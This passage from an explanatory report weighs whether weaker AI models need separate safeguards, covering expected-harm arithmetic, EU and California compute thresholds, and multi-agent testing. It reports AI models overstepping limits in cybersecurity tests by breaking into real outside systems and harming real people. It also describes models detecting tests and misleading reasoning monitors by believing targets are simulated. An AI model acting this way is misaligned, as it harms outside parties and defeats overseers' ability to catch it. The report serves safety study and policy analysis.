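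These figures come from different tests, so the calculation isn't conclusive, but it suggests that training produced much of the improvement. The Opus 5.5 results support this, because awareness shaped the model's choices less often (36% of transcripts) but its sandbox rate was almost the same. It is less certain that the improvement would carry over to other situations, since Anthropic may have trained its newer models on cases that resemble the test.

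Models of similar strength also behaved differently in AISI's original cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The totals in XenoSpectrum's article imply that GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 1 of 35 runs (3%). The difference is probably too large to be chance, although the two models may not have faced the same mix of challenges.

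To separate the effect of size from the effect of safety training, a developer could train a small model and a large one, each with light and with thorough safety training, and run all four through the same scenarios. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of one small model. Outside researchers can't easily make the same comparison with a large model, because developers rarely publish how they trained their models for safety.

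### Do weaker models need different safeguards?

Weaker models are a separate class of risk in some roles. When a weak model summarises files, a stronger model or a person needs to check the original record before anyone acts on the summary. But strong models need the same precaution, because they also repeated a misled worker's error when they saw only its report.

The best time to check an agent depends more on its developer than on its size. In tests by Ma and colleagues, 75% of GPT-5's refusals and 51% of GPT-5 mini's came after the agent had started the task. For the other six models, large and small, about 10% or less of refusals came that late. If one of those six accepts a harmful request, it will rarely stop later, so a deployer should screen requests before the work begins.

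It may be the strongest models that need special safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that convinces itself its targets are simulated can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5 for this reason. Test awareness is a related problem. The AISI researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Weak models can also give bad reasons for their actions, but they are less likely to detect a test or break into a company's systems.

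Overall, the evidence doesn't support treating weaker models as a separate class of risk. Some very weak models lack a skill that safety requires, but most of the differences are gradual, and many come from the developer's training rather than the model's strength. People do use cheap models far more often than expensive ones, and with less supervision, which affects the total amount of harm. This is the only remaining argument for a separate class, and it concerns how people use the models.

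### How often and how badly

A simple way to combine frequency and severity is:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average severity

In two invented cases, a weak agent returns small deposits and a strong agent manages the agency's main account. The average failure loses £100 for the weak agent and £2,000 for the strong agent.

| | Uses | Failure rate | Average loss | Expected loss |
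|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal use** | | | | |
| Weak agent | 1,000 | 5% | £100 | £5,000 |
| Strong agent | 1,000 | 1% | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| **Heavy use of the weak agent** | | | | |
| Weak agent | 10,000 | 5% | £100 | £50,000 |
| Strong agent | 1,000 | 1% | £2,000 | £20,000 |

When both agents are used equally, the weak agent fails five times as often as the strong one but does a quarter of the damage. They do equal damage when the weak agent handles 4,000 deposits, and the weak agent does more damage when it is used ten times as much as the strong one.

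The strong agent's failures cost more here because the agency gave it control of more money. If a deployer is choosing between two models for the same job with the same permissions, their failures will often be similarly severe, so the failure rate matters most. Severity can still differ, because a stronger model may find more damaging ways to fail.

An average also hides the worst outcomes. Ten failures that cost £2,000 each have the same average cost as nine that cost nothing and one that costs £20,000, but a small agency might survive the £2,000 losses and not the £20,000 one. Widespread use of one cheap model adds a different risk. If thousands of firms rely on it, an attack that works on it once may work at all of them in the same week, so small losses could add up quickly.

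Rare, severe failures are also hard to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems, about one per 47,000 transcripts, and a later search found a fourth. At the first search's rate, a test of 5,000 similar episodes would have about a 90% chance of finding no incidents. An ordinary risk ratio therefore reveals a weak agent's frequent small failures much better than a strong agent's rare serious ones.

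### How laws and company rules treat weaker models

Laws and company frameworks focus on the strongest models. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of general-purpose models below that threshold mainly have to provide documentation and follow copyright rules.

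California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its fullest duties apply only to developers that build models above this threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model, 6 × 10²⁴ for the 70-billion and 4 × 10²⁵ for the 405-billion. Only the largest exceeds the European threshold, and none exceeds California's, yet the two smaller models were safe in less than 5% of cases in *LPS-Bench*. Outsiders usually can't estimate training compute this way for commercial small-tier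 models.

Companies also tend to judge weaker models by comparison with stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach saves work, but a mistake about the stronger model can carry over to the weaker one. Anthropic published the card on 24 July 2026, the day before the AISI tests in which Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, attacked real people. Anthropic has since raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

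Anthropic uses weaker models as a safeguard. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and that Opus 5 does the same for biology. Switching to a weaker model makes sense for misuse, because its help is less valuable to an attacker, but it would make much less sense as a way to prevent operational failures.

There are good reasons for laws to focus on the strongest models. The harms that worry legislators most, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, require a highly capable model. A developer can estimate training compute before it finishes a model, whereas measuring how dangerous the model is takes longer and is more open to dispute. A high compute threshold also spares small companies and university groups from rules designed for the largest developers. Existing law already provides remedies for many ordinary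 harms, so a tenant whose deposit was sent to a stranger can demand it back without an AI law.

This approach gives less attention to harm from many small failures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A million separate losses of £900 would total £900 million, which is around that scale, but they would not normally count as one incident. The AI Act is more flexible, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the number of business users is one of the criteria. The Act also regulates certain high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever the strength of the model, though returning deposits probably isn't among them.

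A stronger objection is that both laws set thresholds for individual models, while some failures appear only when models work together. In the test where Haiku 4.5 read the five false documents for Opus 5, testing Opus 5 alone would have missed almost all of the system's failures, and testing Haiku 4.5 alone would have greatly overstated how often the system failed. A developer could meet every duty for its strongest model without testing the combination that its customers use.

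Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would mean testing more models, each still on its own. It would make more sense to keep strict rules for models that could cause a catastrophe, and to base other duties on what a system does and the damage it could cause. A company that lets agents move its customers' money would then have to test the system that moves it, whichever models that system uses.

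### Testing the weakest member in its actual role

How agents work together can matter as much as the choice of model. Hagag and colleagues found that the share of harmful browser tasks GPT-4o agents completed ranged from 3%, when an orchestrator approved each action in turn, to 38%, when the orchestrator divided the work between two specialists. That range is wider than the range across the six models working alone, and no test of GPT-4o alone could have predicted both results.

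Whether a model accepts information also depends on how it arrives. When Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report, the models accepted it 85% of the time as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time as a message from a fellow agent. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 rejected it every time from a fellow agent but accepted it from a sub-agent. Tests of a weak reader should therefore put it in the position where it will work and send its reports to the real orchestrator through the real channel. Each test also needs several runs, because two runs on the same fact gave different outcomes 13% of the time.

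The letting agency could put false bank details among its tenancy records, run the complete system, and note what the cheap reader passed on and whether any money moved. It could then repeat the same cases with a stronger model as the reader. Comparing the results would show how much safety the agency loses by using the cheap reader.

Suppose the system fails 45% of the time with the cheap reader and 30% with the strong one. If one deposit in 200 is suspicious, as before, the cheap reader would cause about 7.5 extra bad payments in every 10,000 deposits. At £900 each, these payments would cost £6,750, or about 68p per deposit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so reading 20,000 tokens of records once would cost 16 cents. Haiku 5.5 would read them for a fifth of a cent. At these invented failure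 rates, the strong reader would be worth its price unless it had to reread the records many times.
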